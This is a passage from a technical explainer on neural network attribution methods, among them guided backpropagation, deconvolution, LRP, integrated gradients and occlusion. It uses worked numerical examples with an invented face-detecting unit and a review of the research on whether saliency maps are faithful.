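The average filter resembles the patch because a filter's unit is active only if the filter matches the patch at least slightly. The active filters differ from the patch in many ways, but these differences average out. If the weights have standard deviation c, the average filter, counting inactive ones as zero, is c/√(2π) times the patch rescaled to length 1. Because of this rescaling, the average filter is as strong for a faint patch as for a vivid one.

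Pooling makes deconvolution copy the patch too, though less exactly. The largest value in a window probably belongs to an active unit, so the switches send the signal mostly to active units.

Nie and colleagues checked these predictions on a photograph of a tabby cat. With 256 random filters, guided backpropagation showed the cat, while the gradient and deconvolution showed noise. When they added max pooling, deconvolution showed the cat as well. The filters have to be small because averaging out the differences in a small patch takes far fewer filters than doing so in a whole image. They estimate that about 1,000 filters of 3 by 3 by 3 weights are enough for an error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, where every hidden unit sees the whole photograph, 4,096 units were too few and all three methods gave noise.

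They then used an untrained VGG-16, a classifier with 16 layers of weights. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution reproduced the cat in fine detail. An untrained network has learned nothing about cats or faces, so a recognizable face in a map from either method isn't enough to show that a network has a face detector.

The proof doesn't cover trained networks, whose filters no longer point in random directions. Nie and colleagues argue that copying still happens in these networks but becomes selective. First-layer filters respond mostly to edges, so smooth patches disappear, and higher layers remove more patches that activate nothing. This leaves an outline of the main object with little background.

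In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) assume only that the filters are spread evenly over all directions, not that they follow a bell curve. They measured how closely maps from VGG-16 matched the photograph. The trained network's maps matched less closely than an untrained network's, but both matched more closely as they applied the guided rule to more layers. This supports the idea that a trained network still produces a partial copy of the photograph.

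### What the colours no longer mean

In a signed gradient map, reddish lips mean that making the lips redder would raise the neuron's activation. Maps from deconvolution and guided backpropagation can't be read this way, because both methods drop negative signals and the resulting values are no longer rates of change. Springenberg and colleagues state that neither method computes a true gradient.

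Deconvolution and guided backpropagation can even get the sign of a feature's effect wrong. Suppose the redness of the lips feeds into two active hidden units, P and Q, each with a weight of 1. The face unit adds the output of P and subtracts three times the output of Q. Its gradient for redness is 1 − 3 = −2, so redder lips lower its activation. Both methods drop the −3 and give +1, so the lips look red in the picture. Perhaps Q detects lipstick and the face unit responds more strongly to faces without it, but these maps would not show that.

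If the map partly copies the photograph, the lips may look red simply because they are red in the photograph. But maps from trained networks seem to copy colour only weakly. Zheng and colleagues found that the lowest layers of the trained VGG-16 lose most of the colour information, so the maps show mainly edges and textures. Either way, the Stanford lecturer's reading of the red face needs a gradient map to support it.

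### Swapping the neuron

A direct test of whether a map is specific to one neuron is to keep the photograph and start the backward pass from a different neuron. Mahendran and Vedaldi did this with AlexNet and a photograph of a house. They kept the switches and the record of active ReLUs from the forward pass, and started from the most active neuron, a random other neuron, and a random positive mixture of all neurons. The resulting maps barely differed, especially for the deepest layer. They conclude that the map depends mainly on the switches and ReLU states, which don't change with the chosen neuron.

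One of the two layers they tested was pool5, the pooling layer directly above conv5, so this experiment comes close to testing channel 151. But they judged the similarity by eye and show only a few examples. They also report more similarity in the class-score layer than in pool5, so the results for different conv5 channels may differ somewhat.

Surprisingly, plain gradient maps barely changed either, but Nie and colleagues found the opposite. For 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they chose two classes at random, made a map for each class, and measured the pixel-by-pixel distance between the two maps. The distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or deconvolution, in both trained and untrained versions of VGG-16. The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement, because two speckled maps can cover the same object and look alike while their individual pixels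 differ completely. A claim about whether redder lips would raise the activation depends on individual pixels and their signs, so the measured distance is better evidence for it than how alike the maps look.

Nie and colleagues also compared two units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer and found that the weights entering each had almost the same histogram. From this they infer that any two units in the layer have nearly the same guided backpropagation map. The inference is weak because a histogram doesn't show which weight belongs to which input. Shuffling a unit's weights leaves the histogram unchanged but gives a unit that detects something else.

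Zheng and colleagues provide stronger evidence. For each layer of VGG-16, they made maps from the strongest 10% of activations and from the weakest 10% of those above zero. The two sets of maps differed clearly in the lower layers but grew similar in the higher ones. So in a high layer, units that barely respond to a photograph produce much the same map as the units that respond most. But each map covers a group of units, and maps of two individual channels might differ more.

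### Why different neurons give the same picture

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) traced how the choice of neuron gets lost as the signal passes back through the layers toward the input. Their proof concerns the z⁺ rule, which several attribution methods use. Under this rule, each unit passes its share of the signal only to the inputs that contributed positively, in proportion to their contributions, so each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix (a grid of numbers) with no negative entries.

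A layer with two units, A and B, shows the effect. Suppose every layer passes 60% of each unit's signal straight down and 40% across to the other unit:

| Layers passed | Start from A | Start from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

After three layers, the signal's starting point hardly matters. The product of the matrices approaches rank one, so every starting signal produces nearly the same pattern and mainly its strength varies. The software removes that difference too when it rescales the maps for display. Negative weights can keep the patterns distinct. If one of the two crossing weights were −0.4 instead of 0.4, the signals from A and B would stay at right angles through any number of layers.

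The proof covers Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation and the version of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) that uses only positive contributions. It doesn't cover deconvolution or guided backpropagation, which apply a ReLU to the backward signal and so make the backward pass nonlinear. Sixt and colleagues tested these two methods by putting two random signals into the final layer, propagating both backward, and computing their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns differ only in strength. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, both methods reached at least 0.99. Maps for the correct class and for a random class were also almost identical.

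Plain gradients don't converge in this way, and neither do SmoothGrad and other methods that average gradients. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values doesn't converge either, and neither does the equivalent basic rule of LRP. Among the methods with truly modified rules, only DeepLIFT didn't converge. This method, developed by Shrikumar and colleagues, compares activations with those for a reference image. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets them influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that influence, DeepLIFT converged too.

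In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) instead attribute LRP's nearly identical maps to the ReLU states and switches, which let the signal reach the same units whichever class it comes from. Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation, and their case is stronger because the gradient uses the same ReLU states and switches and still distinguishes classes.

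Gu and colleagues also suggest a remedy that can be applied to internal units. They propose making a second map for the opposite of the chosen neuron, for example by reversing the signs of its incoming weights, and subtracting it from the first to cancel the parts common to both. According to Sixt and colleagues, the subtraction doesn't stop the convergence, so little may be left to display for a unit many layers above the pixels.

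The findings apply only partly to channel 151. A conv5 unit in AlexNet is just five convolutional layers from the pixels, so there are fewer layers in which to lose information about which unit was chosen. Its map also starts from a single unit, whereas the random signals in the convergence test involved the whole final layer. In convolutional layers, signals mix quickly among the channels at one position but spread only gradually to other positions. A map may therefore still show the unit's position after losing most of the information about its channel.

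### Can the maps still locate what a unit responds to?

One defense of these maps is that researchers rarely draw them for arbitrary photographs. Zeiler and Fergus used the nine images that activated a channel most, and Springenberg and colleagues used the top ten. If the maps for a channel's top images all show the same pattern, it seems reasonable to attribute the pattern to the channel.

The best example for this view is a layer 5 channel in Zeiler and Fergus's network. The nine image patches that activate it most appear to have little in common, but their deconvolution pictures all show the grass in the background rather than the objects in front. A method that only copied the most prominent outlines would have shown the objects, so the choice of channel must have had some effect. Zeiler and Fergus also covered parts of three photographs and found that a channel's activity dropped when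 they covered the region marked by deconvolution. This supports the location shown in the deconvolution pictures, but not the colours.

Mahendran and Vedaldi note, however, that a top image already represents the neuron before the backward pass begins. Any method that partly copies its input will produce nine faces from nine portraits. To test whether the faces come from the neuron or from the choice of images, one could keep the nine portraits and start the backward pass from other conv5 channels at the same positions. If the faces remain, they come from the choice of images. If they fade in those maps but not in channel 151's, then channel 151's map adds information about the neuron beyond what the images show.

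The maps show the receptive field more reliably, but only because the architecture determines its area, which anyone can calculate without a map. When Mahendran and Vedaldi replaced the filters in the backward pass with random ones and discarded the switches and ReLU states, the picture still covered the same area. The bright part is smaller than the full field, but changing the brightness scale made the rest visible, so the apparent size of a spot depends partly on the display settings.

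Guided maps can also help find the main object in a photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi used maps of the top class score in AlexNet to separate objects from backgrounds in 4,276 images, many of them from classes outside the network's training set. They measured the overlap with hand-drawn outlines, where 100% is a perfect match:

| Starting point for the outline | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 57.07% |
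| Guided backpropagation | 55.57% |
| Deconvolution | 48.26% |
| A fixed blob in the centre | 46.27% |

Guided backpropagation was clearly better than the blob at outlining main objects, and deconvolution was only slightly better. This ability is a drawback when studying a face unit. The face is the main object in a portrait, so a method that outlines main objects will outline the face whether or not the unit responds to it.

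Zheng and colleagues suggest reading such maps as pictures of the information that reaches the decision. They feed the map back into the network as an input image and check whether the network makes the same decision. On CIFAR-10, decisions that stayed the same were more often correct. A similar test could check whether channel 151's guided backpropagation map activates the channel. But the network never trained on images like these maps, so a weak response would be hard to interpret.

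### Newer backward rules

Researchers still use the guided rule. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) applies it to heart recordings. *DEX-AR* (2026) drops negative gradients in models that process both images and text, which raised the overlap between map and object from 24.54% to 33.05% on the LLaVA model. Like the outlines above, this score measures whether the map overlaps the object, so a copy of the object's outline could also score well.

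Other recent work treats the modified backward rule as a choice that changes what the map explains. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) describes removing negative gradients as one way to replace a network with a smoother substitute. The map then explains the substitute, so someone has to show separately that the substitute behaves like the network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists modified backward rules among the hidden choices that commonly cause attributions to fail, and gives guided backpropagation as its example.

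Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, soften the ReLU rule without discarding negative signals. Their method multiplies each signal by the probability that the ReLU would be active if its input varied slightly around z, whereas the ordinary rule passes all or none of the signal. They also soften max pooling, and leave the forward run unchanged.

For the portrait with pale eyes, suppose each ReLU's input varies with a standard deviation of 0.3. The output ReLU then passes 84% of its signal, the contrast ReLU 16% and the lip ReLU 75%. The map is about +0.27 for the cheeks, −0.27 for the eyes and +1.26 for the lips. The lips dominate, as they should, and the faint marks on the cheeks and eyes show that a larger change in contrast could matter. The map doesn't exactly predict the effect of very small changes, but it keeps the information about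 the lips that both older methods lost.

Satkiewicz and colleagues tested the rule on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. Replacing gradients with the softened signals improved scores in 46 of 60 comparisons of faithfulness, stability and localization. They also measured how much a map changes when a different class is chosen, the closest counterpart to choosing a different neuron, but left that measure out of their ranking.

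Following the softened signal for ten steps, changing the photograph a little each time, with "ostrich" as the chosen class, added necks, eyes and beaks to photographs that contained no ostrich. This is stronger evidence, because a method that only copied its input could not have added them. The procedure needs only a number to increase, so it would also work on channel 151. A useful test there would be whether faces appear in photographs without any.

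## Can the activation be divided fairly among the pixels?

Several methods divide a unit's activation into one share per pixel, with the shares adding up to the total. But the size of each share depends on a reference image or a splitting rule, and changing either can turn a pixel's share from positive to negative. The shares also don't reliably predict how changing a pixel would affect the activation.

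Economists face a similar problem when they divide the cost of a joint project among participants whose demands interact. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* notes that its method, integrated gradients, corresponds to a known solution to that problem, Aumann–Shapley cost sharing. For a face unit, the activation corresponds to the total cost and the pixels to the participants.

### Adding up gradients along a path

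The gradient at the photograph misses features that have saturated, such as the very red lips of the invented face unit. Integrated gradients avoid this by collecting gradients from many images between a baseline and the photograph. For a photograph x, a baseline x′ and a unit with activation a, the share of pixel value i is

shareᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ gᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

Here gᵢ is the gradient of a with respect to value i, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. With a black baseline, the software brightens the photograph from black in equal steps, computes the gradient at each step, and averages the results. It then multiplies each average by the difference between the photograph and the baseline at that pixel.

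*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* applies the formula to network outputs, but it works for any number with a gradient almost everywhere, including a unit of channel 151. The first-order formula gives the change in the activation at each small step, and adding up these changes gives a(x) − a(x′), so the shares are complete.

Take the invented unit with cheek brightness c = 0.8, eye brightness e = 0.3 and lip redness r = 0.7, where the activation is 1.5. On a black baseline, all three inputs and the activation are zero. A fraction t of the way along the path, the sum inside the output ReLU is t + min(1, 1.4t) − 0.5. It becomes positive at t = 0.208, and the lips saturate at t = 0.714. The cheeks therefore have a gradient of +2 and the eyes −2 for 79.2% of the path, while the lips have a gradient of +2 for 50.6% of it:

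- Cheeks: 0.8 × 2 × 0.792 = +1.267
- Eyes: 0.3 × (−2) × 0.792 = −0.475
- Lips: 0.7 × 2 × 0.506 = +0.708

These add up to 1.5, and the lips now receive credit even though their gradient at the photograph itself is zero.

In practice, the software replaces the integral with a sum. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* finds that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and recommends checking the total and adding steps if it is off. For the invented unit, five steps give a total of 1.36. Twenty steps give the correct total of 1.5, but the individual shares are still slightly wrong (1.28, −0.48 and 0.70), so the check can miss errors that cancel out.

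### Choosing the baseline

The negative share for the eyes looks strange, because this unit responds to eyes that are darker than the cheeks. But the eyes in the portrait are brighter than the black baseline, and that extra brightness lowers the contrast. Other baselines give other results:

| Baseline | Cheeks | Eyes | Lips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +1.267 | −0.475 | +0.708 | 1.5 |
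| Eyes and cheeks both at 0.8, no lip redness | 0 | +0.792 | +0.708 | 1.5 |
| White | −0.317 | +1.108 | +0.708 | 1.5 |
| Average of the black and white results | +0.475 | +0.317 | +0.708 | 1.5 |

Every row is a complete and correct calculation for the same unit and the same portrait. The shares explain why the unit responds more to the portrait than to a black image when the baseline is black, and why it responds more to the portrait than to a face whose eyes and lips don't stand out when the second baseline is used. A map of "the contribution of the eyes" therefore has no definite meaning until its maker names the baseline.

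Completely black eyes make the problem worse. With e = 0, the activation rises to 2.1, and brightening the eyes to match the cheeks would reduce it to 0.5. Yet a black baseline gives the eyes a share of zero, because the formula multiplies by the difference between the photograph and the baseline, which is zero for black pixels. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) describes the same problem for a network that recognizes blackbirds. The problem is especially likely to affect a face unit, because pupils, nostrils and eyebrows are often nearly black.

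The sign of a share can also mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* shows a map, made with a black baseline, for a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The shares are negative inside the lesions and positive at their edges, which the researchers take to mean that the network focuses on the boundary. They may be right, but a network that responds to dark spots on brighter tissue could also produce negative shares inside the spots, for the same reason that the eyes have negative shares in the first row of the table.

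The paper recommends a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image or an image of pure noise. For a unit behind a ReLU, the first condition excludes very little, because every image that leaves the unit inactive scores exactly zero. All three baselines in the table meet this condition. The second condition depends on what someone regards as the absence of a face.

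Lundstrom and colleagues list several ways around the choice of baseline, including averaging over black and white baselines, using training photographs as baselines, and following a path that gradually removes blur instead of darkness. Averaging gives the eyes and cheeks of the invented unit sensible positive shares. But the result still depends on which baselines are averaged, and using more dark baselines than light ones would push the eyes' share back toward negative values.

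### Do rules of fairness leave only one answer?

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* defends integrated gradients mainly by stating rules that a fair division should satisfy. The researchers had looked for an experimental test, but found none that could separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network or an unnatural test image. Besides completeness, they propose these rules:

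- A pixel that never affects the function gets a share of zero.
- If a function is a weighted sum of two others, its shares are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Two networks that give the same output for every image get the same shares, however they are built. The paper calls this implementation invariance.
- Two inputs that can be swapped without changing the function get equal shares, provided their values are equal in the photograph and in the baseline.

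The paper claims that a method satisfies the first three rules and completeness only if it adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the photograph, and that only the method using the straight path also satisfies the last rule.

The first claim turned out to be false. It relies on a theorem about costs that never fall when demand rises, but a face unit's activation can fall when a pixel gets brighter. Lundstrom and colleagues show that paths that double back also satisfy the rules, although the theorem leaves them out. They repair the claim by adding a rule that no share may be negative if moving toward the photograph never lowers the function. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives several sets of rules that only integrated gradients satisfies. The mathematics is now sound, but there is still disagreement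 about which rules to require. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), for instance, considers curved paths, which keep the other properties but may not preserve symmetry.

Even the original rules allow more than one answer if a method may average over several paths. Suppose a unit outputs the larger of two values, and the left eye supplies 5.1 and the right eye 5. On the straight path from zero, the left eye's value is always larger, so integrated gradients give it the whole 5.1 and the right eye nothing. The Shapley–Shubik method averages over the orders in which the eyes could be added. The left eye adds 5.1 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, for an average of 2.6. The right eye adds 5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, for an average of 2.5. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* discusses a similar case and calls the preference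 for either result "somewhat subjective".

If the left eye then dims to 4.9, integrated gradients transfer all the credit to the right eye. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that the method can be this sensitive to the image for a common class of functions. Max pooling also selects the largest of several values throughout AlexNet, so two nearly identical portraits could have noticeably different maps. The Shapley–Shubik method would be steadier, but computing it exactly for a photograph with thousands of pixels is impractical because there are too many possible orders.

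### Dividing the activation layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the activation without following a path of images. It starts by giving the chosen unit a relevance equal to its activation, and every other unit in the layer a relevance of zero. Each unit then passes its relevance to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

relevance passed from j to i = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × relevance of j

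Here zᵢⱼ is the value of input i times its weight, and zⱼ is the sum of these products. An input's relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the units above it. Because the fractions add up to 1, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, which is called conservation. In real networks, zⱼ usually also includes a constant, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) points out that this constant absorbs part of the relevance.

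For the portrait with very red lips, the input to the invented unit's output ReLU is 1.5, with 1.0 from the contrast and 0.5 from constants. The basic rule assigns the 1.0 to the contrast ReLU and splits it into +1.6 for the cheeks and −0.6 for the eyes, so only 1.0 of the 1.5 reaches the pixels. The lips get nothing because their ReLU outputs zero. The rule, which here amounts to multiplying gradient by pixel value, therefore misses saturated features too.

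Practical versions of LRP often use other rules, which can conserve the total but divide it quite differently. If the lip term is written as 1 − ReLU(1 − 2r), the z⁺ rule, which ignores negative contributions, gives the cheeks the whole 1.5. If the term is written as the equivalent ReLU(2r) − ReLU(2r − 1), the rule gives the cheeks 0.625 and the lips 0.875. This violation of implementation invariance is the main objection to LRP in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*.

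Someone who wants to know how this particular network reaches its result might accept the violation, because the two networks reach it in different ways. But conservation alone can't justify a map. Under another rule, each unit splits its relevance equally among all its inputs, ignoring both the weights and the photograph. This conserves the total perfectly, but the resulting map shows only the face-detecting neuron's receptive field. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) use the rule for that purpose in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*.

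Some evidence suggests that LRP maps of faces reflect the network. Crawford, Margalit and colleagues (2020), in *Validation and generalization of pixel-wise relevance in convolutional neural networks*, took VGG-16 networks with filters learned from either ImageNet or a collection of faces, and trained new final layers to recognize 101 people or classify their gender. The networks with face-trained filters relied more on the eyes and nose, and those with ImageNet filters relied more on outer features such as hair. Blacking out the most relevant pixels reduced accuracy toward chance. For three of the four combinations of filters and task, accuracy fell less when the blacked-out pixels came from the map of a network with the other kind of filters.

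These results concern class scores. But channel 151's filters also come from ImageNet, so it too may rely partly on hair.

### Following one channel

An LRP map of a class score mixes the contributions of all the channels. Achtibat and colleagues separate them with a mask. On the backward pass, their method, concept relevance propagation (CRP), sets the relevance of every other channel in a layer to zero and lets only the chosen channel's relevance continue to the pixels:

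relevance passed from j to i = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × mⱼ × relevance of j

The mask mⱼ is 1 for units in the chosen channel and 0 for the rest of the layer. The calculation can start in either of two places:

- If it starts from the channel's own activations, each of the 169 units in channel 151 begins with its activation as its relevance. The map shows which pixels supply the channel's response, whatever class the network chooses.
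- If it starts from a class score and applies the mask at conv5, the map shows which pixels affect that class score through channel 151.

The difference matters because a channel can respond strongly without affecting the result. In one layer of a ResNet classifier, Achtibat and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.111 between neurons' average activation and their relevance. Learning what channel 151 responds to requires starting from its activations, and explaining a single unit requires keeping only one of the 169 positions. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) makes a similar distinction for integrated gradients. Its measure, conductance, is the amount of the output's attribution that flows through a hidden neuron, which differs from a division of the neuron's own activation.

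Relevance adds up, so a researcher can total it over a region or a channel. Achtibat and colleagues found that, in a photograph of a dog, a "fur" channel contributed more to the class "dog" than an "eye" channel did. The ordinary map gave the opposite impression because the eye's relevance fell on far fewer pixels and so looked brighter. Likewise, the brightest spot on a map of channel 151 might be a pupil even though the cheeks have a larger total.

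Channel maps can also correct a first impression. One channel's top images included a bird with a striking red spot on its head, and Achtibat and colleagues admit that such details had distracted them. The channel's map highlighted stripes on the bird's breast, which matched a similar pattern in the other images. It is plausible that the channel responds to this pattern, but they checked this only by looking at the pictures.

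### Attribution in vision transformers

Newer image networks are often vision transformers, which cut a photograph into patches and let each patch take in information from the others. The network computes the strength of each connection, called attention, from the photograph itself, then multiplies it by the content of the patches, called the values. LRP has to divide each product's contribution to the activation between the attention and the value, and it isn't obvious how much belongs to each. Integrated gradients need no new rule, because they use only ordinary gradients.

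*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) reports that the standard LRP rules often fail on vision transformers. It describes a transformer version, AttnLRP, that splits the relevance between the attention and the values, and traces the attention's share back through the attention calculation. *Playing the network backward* describes the main alternative, which treats the attention as fixed and sends all the relevance through the values. This conserves more of the total relevance, but the resulting map can't show which pixels caused the network to attend to a patch.

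Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, measured how much of the total relevance survives. AttnLRP's treatment of attention kept 0.29 of it and fixed attention kept 0.82, but AttnLRP's version located the object better on a standard transformer. They also tested transformers that reduce the image's resolution in stages. When they extended the older rules to these networks in the obvious way, the relevance either fell to exactly zero or grew several times too large. The maps still located objects well, so a map can look convincing even when it fails completely as a division of the activation.

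Their own method, HiLRP, sorts a transformer's operations into four types and gives each type a rule that conserves relevance. The backward pass can start from any single number. In their demonstration, it starts from a score for how similarly a network represents a photograph and its mirror image, but it could just as validly start from a hidden unit's activation.

Part of a transformer's activation may come from the positions of the image patches rather than the pixels' colours. The network receives a code for each patch's position, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that earlier methods wrongly ignored the relevance of these codes. When the researchers included it, the maps spread across whole objects instead of a few patches. Maps made only from the position codes did about as well as AttnLRP when the researchers altered the marked patches. If a transformer unit responds to a face partly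 because of where the face's patches lie, dividing the activation among colours alone leaves out part of the explanation.

### Shifting the pixel values

Image software may store black as 0 or as −1, and a network can give the same results either way. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* tests whether its saliency maps also stay the same. The researchers trained a network to recognize handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a copy for values from −1 to 0. If the shift is m and a first-layer unit has weights w and constant b, changing the constant to b − w·m cancels the shift exactly. The two networks therefore have the same activations and gradients for every digit. Their maps compared as follows:

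| Method | Map after the shift |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Same |
| Guided backpropagation | Same |
| Gradient times pixel value | Different |
| LRP, basic rule | Different |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | Different |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Same |

For example, suppose that for the invented unit, the software subtracts 1 from the brightness of the cheeks and eyes, so that zero means white instead of black. Multiplying gradient by value now gives the eyes (−2) × (−0.7) = +1.4 instead of −0.6. For integrated gradients, the same baseline of zeros now represents a white face instead of a black one, and the eyes' attribution changes from −0.475 to +1.108.

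One reply is that the baseline is an image too, so it should shift along with the photograph. The difference between them and the gradients along the path then stay the same, so the map can't change. This is why the black baseline passed the test.

The researchers also constructed shifts that made the black baseline fail. One shift added a checkerboard to every image. Another added a faint pattern calculated to make the map of one digit show a hand-drawn cat, although the network's output was unchanged. But their black baseline was a uniform image with the lowest pixel value, so it left out the added pattern. Adding the pattern to the baseline as well would restore the original map. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the baseline for integrated gradients must be specified as a picture, but weak evidence against the method itself.

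The reply doesn't work for basic LRP or the product of gradient and value, because both implicitly use zero as the reference. The warning applies to channel 151, because an input of zeros to its network is the average training image, not a black one.

### Why a share doesn't predict the effect of a change

A positive share does not mean that raising a pixel's value would raise the activation. In the invented unit, brighter eyes lower the activation, but their share can be negative or positive depending on the baseline. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem is general.

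In a simple example, three units each depend only on eye brightness e, and each has an activation of 1 for a portrait with e = 0.5. Because e is the only input, completeness requires its share to equal the unit's activation for the portrait minus its activation for the baseline, a black image.

| Unit | Activation | Activation at the baseline | Share of the eyes | Effect of slightly darker eyes |
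|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | min(5e, 1.5 − e) | 0 | +1 | Raises the activation |
| B | 1.5 − e | 1.5 | −0.5 | Raises the activation |
| C | 2e | 0 | +1 | Lowers the activation |

A and C have the same share but respond in opposite directions to a small change near the portrait. A and B respond identically there, yet their shares have opposite signs. The share depends on the response at the black baseline, while the effect of a small change depends only on the response near the portrait. The gradient is −1 for A, −1 for B and +2 for C, which gives the correct direction for all three.

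The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a function is a sum of separate functions of each pixel, a pixel's share depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients meet both conditions, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley's approach to sharing. The theorem also has two assumptions:

- The baseline lies outside the range of changes that someone is asking about.
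- The possible networks include ones that behave in any chosen way near the photograph and follow simple, piecewise linear functions elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this.

Someone might use a pixel's share to decide between two possible behaviours, such as whether darker eyes raise or lower the activation. Under these assumptions, for any share and any behaviour near the photograph, there is a network that has that share and behaves that way. No way of reading the share can therefore guarantee better results than a guess that ignores the map. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the proof to groups of pixels, so treating the eyes as a single region doesn't avoid the problem.

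This is a worst-case guarantee over a rich class of networks, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that it doesn't mean integrated gradients fail for every network. Most attribution methods are correct for linear models, and training might favour networks whose shares are informative. But they offer two kinds of evidence that the problem isn't confined to contrived cases.

For simple functions of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve, the sign of the share gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time for suitable baselines. Researchers also ran experiments on five tables of data and three collections of small images. They trained ten networks for each, changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, and recorded whether the output rose or fell and whether it changed much. Integrated gradients and SHAP predicted these results about as well as random guessing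 in almost every case.

Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and a third local method did better on some of the tabular datasets, but on the images they too were close to guessing. So the experiments don't show that gradients are better for photographs. The experiments also concern class scores and single pixels, whose effects can be tiny, whereas reddening the lips changes hundreds of pixels together. A map of channel 151 might do better on such changes, but the experiments give no reason to assume so.

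*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When inputs are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels are, equally good models can rely on different inputs. No ranking of the inputs can then be complete, faithful to each model and the same for all of them. This matters if one map has to hold for every retrained copy of a network. It does not stop anyone from explaining channel 151 in one fixed network, because the ranking then has to match only that network.

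Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about a fixed network, then running it on many altered inputs. They prove that enough runs will reveal whether an input matters, as long as the output can't change arbitrarily fast. In their example with ten pixels, about 20,000 runs detect a real effect more than 90% of the time and never report a false one. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so nobody can test every possible change to a face, but testing one specific change, such as darker eyes, takes one extra run.

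## What happens when parts of the face are covered or changed?

Covering part of a photograph and running the network again directly measures how much a unit's activation depends on that part. This needs no backward pass and no rule for dividing the activation among pixels. But something has to replace the covered part, and the choice of replacement can determine whether covering the eyes lowers or raises the activation. A better test of the claim about darker eyes and rosier lips is to darken the eyes and redden the lips slightly.

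### Sliding a patch across the portrait

Researchers call the covering method occlusion. It has four steps:

1. Run the photograph through the network and record the unit's activation.
2. Cover a small square in the top left corner with grey, and record the activation again.
3. Move the square a few pixels and repeat, until it has passed over the whole photograph.
4. At each position, draw the drop in activation, which is the original value minus the new one.

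A large drop over the mouth means the unit responds much less when a grey square hides the mouth. A negative drop means that hiding an area raised the activation. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) classifies occlusion as an input modification method, which treats the network as a black box. The occlusion map is made from the chosen unit's own activations, so it always depends on that unit, while a guided backpropagation map may not.

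The main disadvantage of occlusion is the amount of computation. Zhou and colleagues moved a patch 11 pixels square in steps of three pixels. On a photograph 227 pixels wide, that makes 73 positions across and 73 down, or 5,329 runs of the network, while a gradient map needs one forward pass and one backward pass. But each run gives the activations of every unit, so the same 5,329 runs produce occlusion maps for all 43,264 units of conv5, whereas separate gradient maps would take 43,264 backward passes.

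The size of the patch affects what the map can show. Artists estimate that a face is about five eye-widths across, so in a face 70 pixels wide, each eye is about 14 pixels wide. An 11-pixel patch would leave part of the eye visible, perhaps enough to keep the unit active. A 40-pixel patch would hide the whole eye, but often the eyebrow and part of the nose too, so the map would be blurry. Making maps with several patch sizes helps because some features may show up only when a patch covers them completely.

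### How far from its centre a unit responds

Zhou and colleagues measured receptive-field widths from occlusion maps like these. They chose each unit's top images from a set of 200,000, about half showing scenes and half showing objects. Before averaging a unit's maps, they centered each one on the unit's position.

The saliency map for a single portrait might show the eyes. When the maps of different portraits are averaged, the eyes blur together because they fall in different places. The average therefore shows mainly the area in which changes affect the unit.

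In pool5, the pooling layer above conv5, the measured receptive fields averaged 70.3 pixels wide and covered only about 13% of the area that the architecture allows. Widths varied considerably between units in the layer, with a standard deviation of 21.6 pixels. The average was almost the same, 72.0 pixels, in a network trained on scenes. The measured widths probably depend partly on the size of the patch, because a larger patch might have affected the units from further away.

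*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* shows that a pixel's influence on a unit follows a bell curve, strongest at the centre of the unit's receptive field. In an occlusion map, covering a patch near the centre therefore tends to cause a larger drop in the unit's activation, whatever the patch hides. If the nose lies at the centre and the ears near the edge, a larger drop for the nose doesn't prove that the unit is specialized for noses. Repeating the test with the photograph shifted so that an ear lies at the centre would show whether the larger drop comes from the nose or from its position.

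### Eyes that can stand in for each other

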